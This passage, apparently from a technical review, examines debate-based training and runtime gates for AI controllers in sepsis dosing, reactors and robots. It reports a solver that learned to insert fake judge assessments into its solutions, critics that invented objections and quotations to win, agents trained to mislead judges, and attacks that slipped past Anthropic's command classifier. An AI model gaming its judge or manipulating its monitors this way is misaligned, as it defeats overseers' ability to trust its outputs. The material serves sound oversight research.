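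They then added debates. One agent argues for the dose under evaluation, and its opponent argues for the dose the baseline policy would have given. The agents don't use language. An argument consists of pointing to one of the 44 features, and the agents take turns until each has cited three. The judge sees only those six values and the two doses, and gives each dose a score. The debate reward is 5 if the dose under evaluation scores higher, −5 if it scores lower and 0 for a tie. The policy learns from a mixture:

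r = (1 − λ) × r_env + λ × r_debate

Here r_env is the clinical reward, and λ sets the weight of the debates. When λ is 0, the policy is the baseline, and when it is 1, the policy learns from debates alone.

The judge is a small neural network that stands in for a doctor. Sukovic and Radanovic trained it on pairs of doses, each containing the recorded dose and a randomly chosen alternative. They assumed that a doctor would always prefer the recorded dose, and didn't ask doctors for their preferences. When the judge was given six random features, it picked the recorded dose 65% of the time (chance would give 50%). When trained agents chose the six features to support the recorded dose, its accuracy rose to nearly 90%. Features picked by SHAP, a standard method for ranking inputs by their influence on a model's output, raised it to only about 70%.

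In the test where the judge was nearly 90% accurate, nobody argued for the wrong dose. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore trained new agents to mislead the judge and let them choose half of the evidence. These agents lowered the judge's accuracy only to about 85% when they faced agents trained by debating, but to 38% when they faced an agent trained to select evidence without an opponent. This comparison is the study's best evidence for debate itself, because the agents they faced differed in whether they had trained against an opponent.

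Sukovic and Radanovic trained policies with four values of λ. The table shows what each value does to the rewards and how often the resulting policy chose the same dose as the baseline.

| λ | Reward for survival | Reward for winning one debate | Same dose as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 35% |

At λ = 0.25, the policy departed from the baseline in about half of all cases. Removing the clinical reward entirely raised that share by only 14 percentage points. Where the doses differed, the judge increasingly favoured the new policy's dose as λ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic describe a mild trade-off between the judge's approval and estimated patient outcomes. Even the policy trained on debates alone stayed competitive. In their conference slides, they conclude that a moderate share of debate reward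 is enough for the judge to strongly prefer a policy's decisions.

A moderate λ can still give debates a lot of influence. With λ at 0.25, winning all 13 debates in an average stay earns 16.25 points before discounting, more than the 11.25 for the patient's survival. An engineer who combined debate rewards with a plant's energy or safety penalties would need to do the same calculation, because λ alone doesn't show which reward dominates over a whole run.

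Sukovic and Radanovic also replaced the debates with a judge that saw all 44 features. The resulting policies agreed with the recorded doses about as often as the policies trained on debates. Their estimated outcomes were better, and the difference seemed to grow with λ. So the six features gave the judge most, but not all, of what it needed. The worse outcomes might be acceptable if the judge were a busy doctor or plant operator who couldn't weigh 44 numbers at once.

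The weakest part of the study is the evaluation, because the policy was never used to treat patients. Sukovic and Radanovic estimated outcomes with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to old records in which the doctors happened to act as the policy would have. With 25 options at each of 13 steps, few complete records match closely, so the estimate can depend on a small number of patients. They also found that mortality was lowest where the recorded doses were close to the policy's recommendations. This doesn't establish that the doses improved survival, because patients who are hard to treat may also receive unusual doses.

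The artificial preferences are another problem, because they taught the judge to side with the doctor. The policy learned from recorded doses, so the training debates compared the dose a doctor had given with the dose the baseline would give. The good results at λ = 1 may therefore come more from the doctors' skill than from the debates. The study shows that a debate reward can train a working sequential policy, but not that debate can supervise a policy that has become better than its supervisors.

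### Later work on dosing and robots

Later research has improved parts of this design but has not repeated the whole. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also studies sepsis, using a language model that consults a simulation of how the patient would respond, but it has no debates. On 725 logged episodes, the agent had the highest estimated value by two of three statistical methods. By the third, which Sukovic and Radanovic used, it was competitive but not best. The ranking of policies can therefore depend on how researchers estimate value from the records. The agent also had the lowest rate of unsafe doses, whereas conventional reinforcement learning tended towards extreme overdoses.

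Work on simulated robots has come closer to physical control. In *Debate2Create* (2025), one language model proposes changes to a robot's body, and another criticises them and writes the reward function for training the robot to move. The debate is cooperative because both models work on improving the same design. Each round trains 16 policies in a physics simulator, which ranks them by how far the robot travels and how soon. Language-model judges comment on speed, stability and energy use but don't decide which design wins.

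Five rounds of this produced scores 18–35% higher than generating the same number of designs without feedback. The reward functions also raised scores for robots with their original bodies in four of five cases. A hopping robot's score, for example, rose from 4,183 to 5,383. The exception was a swimming robot, whose score fell slightly, from 926 to 904. The critic also detected robots oscillating to collect reward and added a penalty for moving backwards.

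*Debate2Create* avoids the hardest part of debate training because distance is easy to measure. When quality is hard to measure, the policy's reward depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

### Why training is hard on a judge

A judge that is right about 95% of the answers a policy gives before training may be less accurate during training, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that wrongly persuades the judge. At first, the phrase would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. But if each training update raised the odds of the phrase by 10%, half of all answers would contain it after 73 updates.

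This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. A single verdict is much less vulnerable because the policy hasn't had thousands of attempts to find those errors. A smarter judge may only delay the problem. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that a policy trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit that source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless developers add something to prevent it.

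Debate adds a critic that trains at the same time as the policy and earns a reward when the judge rejects a bad answer. As the policy uses a misleading phrase more often, critiques that expose it should earn more reward and become more common too. The judge would then only have to recognise the trick after the critic has pointed it out.

The reading experiments of Arnesen and colleagues offer some support. Without an opponent, the trained model became repetitive, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Models trained in debates quoted more of the story as training went on. Debaters that did well with their own judge also tended to do well with a different one. This correlation was much weaker for models trained without an opponent, which had apparently learned the quirks of one judge. A policy trained on simulated reactor debates could also learn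 the quirks of its judge.

But the critic also trains on the judge's errors. If long or aggressive critiques make the judge reject good answers, the critic will learn to write them. Whether the judge ends up better or worse off depends on the balance between the two sides, which researchers have to determine by experiment.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

The most thorough experiment so far is the Gemini training run by Kenton and colleagues, which used a solver, a critic and a judge. The problems had known answers, but Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure whether the solver was really improving, not to train it. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

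| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. This is a gain of about 2 percentage points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the debate runs had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

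The results after accuracy peaked are more important. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its best. Developers who have an answer key can stop training at the peak. Those training a controller on verdicts alone can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't make the controller less accurate if they train it for too long.

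The judge's performance followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Since the judge model never changed, the decline came entirely from changes in the solutions it judged.

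Some of those solutions were blatant attempts at manipulation. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's assessment. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver didn't learn to do this when it faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

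In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They now think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. This could matter a great deal in a plant, where the case against a valve setting might involve a slow interaction between several variables.

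Even with the limit, the critic didn't give honest advice. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, because it got a reward only when a solution was rejected. Kenton and colleagues accept this in principle because they only want to keep a better solver, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. The behavior would be a bigger concern for a developer who wanted to use the same critic as a runtime checker.

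When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy began much lower, but the rewards still brought it to a similar peak. This is only partly reassuring, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to undo than a goal acquired in training.

Another set of runs used a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. The solver exploited this judge faster, and the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge's performance more stable and brought the solver's accuracy close to that of the standard runs. With the standard judge, the extra reply made no difference. Longer debates may therefore be worthwhile mainly when the judge is weak. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, but they looked at single verdicts, not at how well a judge performs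 over the course of training.

Simpler remedies failed. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred than when it scored solutions singly. Preference pairs therefore don't protect against exploitation if the policy can learn to fool the judge that produces them. Using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two must learn together. The point isn't settled, because they also cite a study that imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled debates and found little benefit from optimising the critic.

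When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, it began exploiting the judge sooner. They suspect that ways of exploiting the judge generalise more easily than mathematical skill, because the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems while the skill is more specific to each problem. If that also holds for plants, learning to fool the judge in a few simulated states would affect the policy's behaviour in many others.

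### Experiments with worse results

In an experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made the judge easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues describe the design as similar to their own, with a solver, a critic and a weaker judge working on mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose here too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training continued.

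A solver can improve even as the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still gets more reward on average, so training still favours it. The signal is weaker and noisier, though, and it disappears if the critic learns to defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often.

Several differences in setup could explain the contrast. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. A critic has few real errors to find there, so it may get more reward by inventing them. Wells and colleagues also capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened it. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they updated all of the policy's parameters.

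The word limits may matter as much as the other factors, since Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate without them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it seems safest to assume that the judge's stability depended on carefully balancing the game.

Protocols with stronger theory behind them also have this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks with checkable answers. This protocol was designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

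### What remains unshown for physical control

None of these experiments trained a policy on an adversarial debate about a continuous physical action. The mathematics results come closest to the intended use of debate, with a weak judge supervising a stronger policy. But a solution to a mathematics problem is complete when the judge sees it, whereas the effects of a valve setting appear slowly and combine with those of many other settings. The debaters would therefore have to offer competing forecasts, and the judge would have to decide which one to believe.

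Developers could run a simulator forward and show the judge the result. This would reduce the delay, but the simulator's errors would carry over into the verdict. If the simulator is accurate and the engineers can write down what they want, they can score the action directly, as in *Debate2Create*. Debate would still be useful where they doubt the simulator, or where they can't say in advance how to weigh trade-offs such as a little more wear on a pump against a slightly lower temperature peak.

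When actions are continuous, the judge may be unable to rank options that differ only slightly. Sukovic and Radanovic tried training their judge on pairs in which the alternative dose of each drug was at most one level away from the recorded dose. This was the hardest version of the task, yet each drug had only five levels. A reactor policy might have to choose between opening the valve 41% and 42%. If the judge's verdicts vary more from one debate to the next than the two settings differ in quality, the policy will learn mostly noise. Debating only larger steps would avoid this, but fine adjustments would then need another source of reward.

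A controller's actions also determine which states it meets next, so adding up debate rewards over time could create a perverse incentive. In the sepsis design, the policy earns points for beating the baseline's proposal in the current state. It could therefore earn more by steering towards states where the baseline performs badly, even if those states are worse for the patient. This behaviour couldn't have appeared in the study, because the policy never influenced a real or simulated patient. Kenton and colleagues couldn't have seen it either, because each of their problems is independent of the others.

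A simulated reactor would allow a direct test. Researchers could choose a cost function, hide it from the debaters and the judge, and train one policy on debate verdicts and another on the judge's unaided opinion. The hidden cost would serve the same purpose as the answer key in the mathematics experiments. By tracking it as the rewards rise, researchers could tell whether the plant keeps running better or the policy has only become better at winning debates.

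## Checking each action before it is carried out

A policy trained on debate verdicts acts alone in deployment, so nobody checks how it handles a particular state. A runtime gate checks each proposed action in the plant's current state. The plant then depends on the quality of the checker and the fallback.

### The parts of a gate

The policy first proposes an action, such as opening the coolant valve to 40%. The gate passes the proposal to a checker with evidence, perhaps the last ten minutes of temperatures and flows. The checker must return a verdict before a deadline. If the checker refuses the action or misses the deadline, the controller carries out the fallback.

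The evidence a checker sees can matter as much as its skill. A valve opening of 40% may be routine in one state and dangerous in another, so a checker that saw only the number couldn't judge it. Similarly, sending code to a private repository is normal, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each command of a coding agent before it runs. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

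A gate can also have more than one checker. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a paper by employees of a robotics company, describes a gate in which the policy and other planners propose up to 16 movements at a time. A trained model ranks the movements by the progress and risk it predicts for each. Separately, a set of fixed rules rejects any movement that would break a limit, for example by colliding with something or overloading a joint. The robot carries out the highest-ranked movement that passes the rules.

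On the robot's own computer, the ranking typically takes 590 milliseconds and the rules take 14. The robot uses the latest available ranking rather than waiting for a new one, and if that ranking is too old, it relies on the rules alone. A debate could replace the ranking in a design like this. It would influence which permitted action the controller prefers, and a late verdict would make the choice worse but would not let a forbidden action through.

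### Switching and minimal correction

Safety filters usually base their verdict on a number. Let h(s) be the distance between a robot and an obstacle in state s, with a negative value if they overlap. The safety value Q(s, a) is a prediction of the smallest h the robot will ever reach if it takes action a now and does its best to stay clear afterwards. A negative Q means that the action would make a collision unavoidable, as far as the filter can tell. The simplest filter then follows a switching rule:

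- if Q(s, a) ≥ 0, carry out the proposed action a
- if Q(s, a) < 0, carry out the safe policy's action instead

The safe policy is a second policy whose only aim is to keep the safety value high.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) used this rule on simulated two-armed robots to test whether a filter trained on some robots would also protect one it hadn't been trained on. The robots did five tasks, such as stacking blocks, with a box in the way. The planner that proposed the movements didn't take the box into account, so any avoidance had to come from the filter. The filter was meant to check 25 movements a second, but each check took 73 milliseconds, too slow for that rate on a physical robot.

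The filter reduced the share of trials in which robots hit the box from 64.1% to 39.8% for robots it had trained on and to 49.8% for robots it hadn't. Results for unfamiliar robots varied widely, and for one of them the filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. The filter also lowered the task completion rate from 32.2% to 23.7% for familiar robots and to 29.4% for unfamiliar ones.

Both the safety value and the safe policy came from trained networks, so the filter could misjudge a proposal, or judge it correctly but replace it with something worse. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter gives no formal guarantee and that collision rates remain fairly high.

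The alternative to switching is minimal correction, which looks for the safe action closest to the proposal:

minimise |a′ − a| over all actions a′ with Q(s, a′) ≥ 0

Suppose the reactor policy proposes opening the valve to 30%, and every setting from 42% upwards is safe. Minimal correction would choose 42%. A switching filter might open the valve fully, which would also be safe but could cool the reactor so much that the reaction stops. But 42% is at the predicted limit, so a small error in the safety value could make it unsafe.

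Minimal correction also takes longer. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, by Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), points out that the search for the closest safe action can be slow in complex systems and has no guaranteed time limit. Switching suits debate better, because one debate gives a yes or a no on one action. Finding the closest acceptable valve setting would take several debates, at 40 seconds each.

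### What happens after a refusal

Refusing a software command usually delays the task but leaves everything as it was. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, the coding agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action.

Some industrial decisions can wait in the same way. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that controls which robot in a factory does which job. AI models can suggest assignments, but these take effect only if they pass fixed checks. If none pass, the system makes no new assignment that round. It can wait because separate controllers keep handling the robots' movements and collision avoidance.

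A reactor can't pause while a debate runs. If the temperature is rising by half a degree per second when the policy proposes more cooling, a 40-second debate lets it rise by 20 degrees, even if the judge approves the proposal. Leaving the cooling valve where it is is also an action, and it may be the worst one available. The debate should therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, which is what the controller will do if the judge rejects it. Otherwise, the judge might reject a mediocre valve setting when the fallback is worse.

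In Zhong and colleagues' system, the robot first brakes if the rules permit no movement. If that isn't enough, it backs up to the last position where it had a permitted movement, then generates more proposals, and finally asks a person to take over. To ensure braking is always possible, the rules forbid any movement that would leave the robot unable to stop in time. A reactor has no equally simple brake, because the chemicals already inside can keep producing heat after the feed stops.

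Refusals have a cost even when the fallback is safe. Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated trials of each version of their system:

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With fixed rules | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The rules prevented most of the collisions but made the robots get stuck more often. Adding the ranking reduced this problem, probably because it helped the robots choose among the permitted movements. The full system completed more tasks than the ranking alone, but the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

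### Falling back on the last approved plan

Hose and colleagues found a way to have a safe fallback ready at every step. Their controller uses a neural network to imitate a slow MPC solver, but the network outputs a plan of ten actions instead of a single one. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It simulates the network's plan with a mathematical model of the system. Every predicted state must be within the limits, and the plan must end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
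2. If the plan passes and has a lower cost than the stored plan from the previous step, the controller chooses the new plan. Otherwise it keeps the stored one.
3. It carries out the first action of the chosen plan.
4. It stores the remaining nine actions, adds one from the backup controller at the end, and keeps this as the fallback for the next step.

The rest of a safe plan is also safe, so the controller always has a fallback. Hose and colleagues prove that if the controller starts with a safe plan and its model predicts the system's behaviour exactly, the system will always stay within its limits, however bad the network is.

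In a simulated test, a drone that had to avoid a wall stayed within its limits in 84.8% of flights when it always followed the network and in 100% when the controller checked the network's plans. In one flight without the check, the plans were safe for 0.6 seconds, then became unsafe, and the drone hit the wall. In the same situation, the controller that checked the plans used its stored plan for three steps and avoided the crash.

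The controller used the stored plan in about 8% of the drone's steps. In a simulated chemical reactor, it did so in 49% of steps, almost always because the stored plan had a lower cost rather than because the new one was unsafe. Frequent use of a good fallback therefore doesn't necessarily indicate danger.

A stored plan could also give a debate more time. If the hypothetical reactor had an approved plan for the next minute, the controller could follow it during a 40-second debate about what to do next. The debate would then have to finish before the plan stops being safe, rather than before the next valve movement. But the plan is only safe if the reactor behaves as the model predicts, and Hose and colleagues leave inaccurate models to future work. If a pump fails during the debate, both the new proposal and the stored plan could be wrong.

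### Does a debate make a better gate than one checker?

No study has compared the two on a physical process. The closest evidence is a language-model experiment by Elasky and colleagues, which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Its debaters had no debate training, and a developer might first try out a debate gate with untrained debaters too.

In the baseline, the weaker judge received only the strong model's defense of its answer. In a debate, the judge also received a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

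The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points in three pairings of models, and changed it by 1.4 and −0.2 points in the other two.

The most important measure of a gate is how many wrong answers it lets through. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published.

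| Debaters and judge | Task | Wrong answers approved without critic | Wrong answers approved with critic | Wrong answers the critic itself approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% | 37% |

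Even in the best case, the judge accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers. A check with error rates like these couldn't be a reactor's only protection, although these were hard problems and newer models would do better.

In one programming problem, a critic that classified answers better than the judge helped the judge reject a faulty program. The task was to build a tree, a branching network, with a given number of points and a given total size. The proposed program accepted some totals that were impossibly small. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement, which all worked, and approved the program. The critic then gave the correct formula for the smallest possible total. The judge used it to construct a case with three points, found that the program gave a wrong result, and rejected the program.

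A correct critique doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In another problem, the critic in the gpt-oss pairing correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge responded with a table that showed the program handling zero correctly, but the table included a step that wasn't in the code. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence. In a sample of its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in 16–31% with one. A plant's judge could make the same mistake if it accepted a debater's account of a flow meter without looking at the reading.

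### A better judge or a second opinion

A developer could also use the extra computation to run a better judge. Elasky and colleagues tried this with the larger Qwen pairing. When the weaker judge saw only the proposed answer, it scored 0.66 out of 1, and a single critique raised its score to 0.85. When they replaced the judge with the same model as the critic, it scored 0.80 without any critique. So most of the benefit came from having a more capable model look at the answer, whether as critic or judge.

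The last column of the earlier table supports the same conclusion. In the three pairings where the critic helped, its own opinion was about as reliable as the judge's final verdict. Developers who trust the stronger model could ask it for a verdict directly. A debate makes more sense if they don't trust it and want a weaker but more trustworthy judge to decide.

That judge would need to notice when the critic is wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), suggests that this often doesn't happen. On the programming problems, the Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it recognised correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is probably because the problems that critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably just approving the critic's opinion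 much of the time.

The update also adds tests on competition mathematics, where the critic raised accuracy by 2.5 and 5.0 percentage points in two pairings and made no clear difference in a third. One commenter objected that the experiments don't test adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accept this description. Their results are therefore evidence about adding a second opinion, and don't show how well a gate would work if its critic were trained to win against the proposer.

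The same team had less success in February 2026, when Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than hearing only one side in 11 of 16 conditions. They traced poor results on one set of programming problems to unclear instructions and faulty tests. A faulty test lets a critic truthfully report that a correct program has failed. A broken sensor in a plant could cause the same problem, because a debater could honestly cite its reading as evidence against a good action.

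These debates were also slow. A full debate about a program took the Qwen models about 5.5 minutes and cost 6 cents, while a debate about a puzzle took the Opus models almost 25 minutes and cost $1.55. By comparison, 40 seconds for a debate about a valve is optimistic, although a valve setting may be easier to discuss than a program. At 6 cents per debate, checking all 86,400 of the reactor's daily decisions would cost about $5,000 a day. Stopping after one critique would reduce the cost by almost two-thirds.

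### People and classifiers as gates

The obvious alternative is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic tested how well this works for commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks. They knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

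Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the classifier had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

Testers became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. An operator who had to approve the reactor's valve settings would reach 50 requests in less than a minute.

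The study has several limitations. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the classifier works. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Finally, the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them carefully, whereas a dangerous valve setting can look like a safe one.

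The decline in attention is the result most likely to carry over to a plant, because it depends more on repetition than on subject matter. People also seem to look harder at larger decisions. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections must be a matter of taste, but the difference is a reason to ask operators to approve temperature targets instead of valve movements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which can work if such changes are rare.

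### What a gate can and can't know

Training has to prepare a policy for states that haven't happened yet, whereas a gate checks the exact action the policy proposes against the current readings, so it can catch a mistake that nobody anticipated. In the drone experiment, the network produced a valid plan for only 72% of the test states, but every checked flight was safe. The gate had an exact model, so it could recognise bad plans by simulating them, without being able to fly well itself.

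Most checkers have less information than that. Zhong and colleagues warn that their rules can't protect against anything missing from the robot's model of its surroundings, such as a transparent object the sensors don't detect or a load that makes braking take longer. Tang and colleagues likewise limit their proof to the conditions their gate represents, and say it doesn't establish physical safety.

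A debate can give the judge new knowledge only if one of the debaters has it. Suppose the reactor's coolant is slowly corroding a part, and no engineer has noticed and no sensor measures it. Both debaters would overlook the corrosion, the judge would approve the valve setting, and further debates would give the same result. A cautious gate could block actions whenever the judge was unsure, but the judge would have no reason to be unsure here. Even if the gate did block the action, the fallback would have been designed by engineers who didn't know about the corrosion either.

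## Deployed states that were never debated

Developers can measure how well a debate-trained policy does in the states that were debated, but the reactor will also reach states where no verdict has rewarded or penalised the policy's actions. This difference between training and deployment states, called distribution shift, is the main risk of letting a debate-trained policy act alone.

### Where new states come from

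The plant changes as valves wear, sensors drift or stick, and a new supplier's feedstock reacts faster than the old supplier's. The policy then receives readings outside the range it trained on, or familiar readings that now correspond to a different plant state.

The policy's own actions can also lead to new states. Suppose the debated states come from the records of human operators, who usually keep the reactor between 78 and 82 °C. If the policy learns to save coolant by running at 84 °C, it will spend its time in states that hardly appear in those records. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simple simulated world that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Nothing changed except its skill, but once it became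 good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

Even if the plant and the policy stay the same, the training data can leave out rare states. A year of one-second records contains about 31.5 million states, so 200,000 debates would cover one in 158 of them. A ten-minute pump fault would get about four debates, and a fault that happens every few years might get none.

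### How far the training error carries over

Count an error whenever the policy chooses an action that a reliable judge would reject. Let p(s) be the share of debated states that are in state s, q(s) the share in deployment, and e(s) the policy's chance of an error in s. The error rate in deployment is

sum of q(s) × e(s) = sum of [q(s) / p(s)] × p(s) × e(s)

The sum of p(s) × e(s) is the error rate in training, and none of the ratios exceeds the largest one, so

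deployed error ≤ largest q(s) / p(s) × training error

Suppose the policy has an average error of 0.1% in training, and a certain sensor fault is present in 0.1% of the debated states. The policy might be wrong in every one of those states and right everywhere else. If the sensor then fails permanently, the fault becomes 1,000 times more common, and the bound rises to 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, so the policy could be wrong in every decision. If its training errors were spread evenly over all states, its error would still be about 0.1%. The average error doesn't distinguish these cases, so developers would have to measure the error separately for each type of fault.

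For a state that never came up in a debate, p(s) is zero and there is no bound. That includes almost every exact state of a plant with continuous measurements, so engineers have to group similar states or assume that nearby states need similar actions. The bound also assumes that e(s) stays the same. If a worn valve lets through less coolant at the same setting, the right action for a given set of readings changes, and the policy can become wrong in states where it used to be right.

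### How small errors compound

Most theory about shifts that a policy itself causes comes from research on imitation learning. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what an expert did in a fixed set of recordings.

Suppose the policy chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and each wrong action costs 1. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so its chance of making that first mistake at any particular step is at most ε. Afterwards it may be in states the expert never visited, where it could be wrong at every remaining step. In a run of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 can therefore cost T, a first mistake at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

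ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the bound as T²ε and points to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, T²ε is 1,000, or one error per step, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the hypothetical reactor, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. If the policy got every step wrong after its first mistake, it would have a 37% chance of finishing without any mistakes. On average, 368 of its actions would be wrong, compared with 1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

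### Labelling the states the policy visits

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert at the controls and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy take control and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

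After a number of rounds, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation. The expert's answers now include how to recover from the policy's own mistakes, which recordings of a skilled expert rarely show. For the best policy, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most

u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error over the states that the successive policies visited, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always get the reactor back to normal within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T. With u = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the first term is 5, compared with 1,000 for behaviour cloning.

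An ε of 0.001 may be harder to reach here, though, because the policy has to learn the right actions in more kinds of states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bound depends on the error a policy can achieve in the states it visits. The theory also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly with u × T, which would mean thousands of rounds, even with unlimited data in each.

The factor u is the bigger concern for a reactor. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Guide Your Learner* that DAgger's advantage requires mistakes to be recoverable, which they often aren't in risk-sensitive settings. If one wrong valve movement can start a runaway reaction that no expert could stop, u may be as large as T, in which case the bound is again T²ε.

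Labelling new states with DAgger doesn't always help much. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians. DAgger helped mainly when the expert knew how uncertain events would turn out. When the expert planned under uncertainty or used a simplified forecast, a single round of training on its decisions worked well. This may matter for debates in a simulator, because if the debaters can look ahead and see that a pump is about to fail, the policy will learn from verdicts that rely on information it won't have.

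### Debating the states the policy reaches

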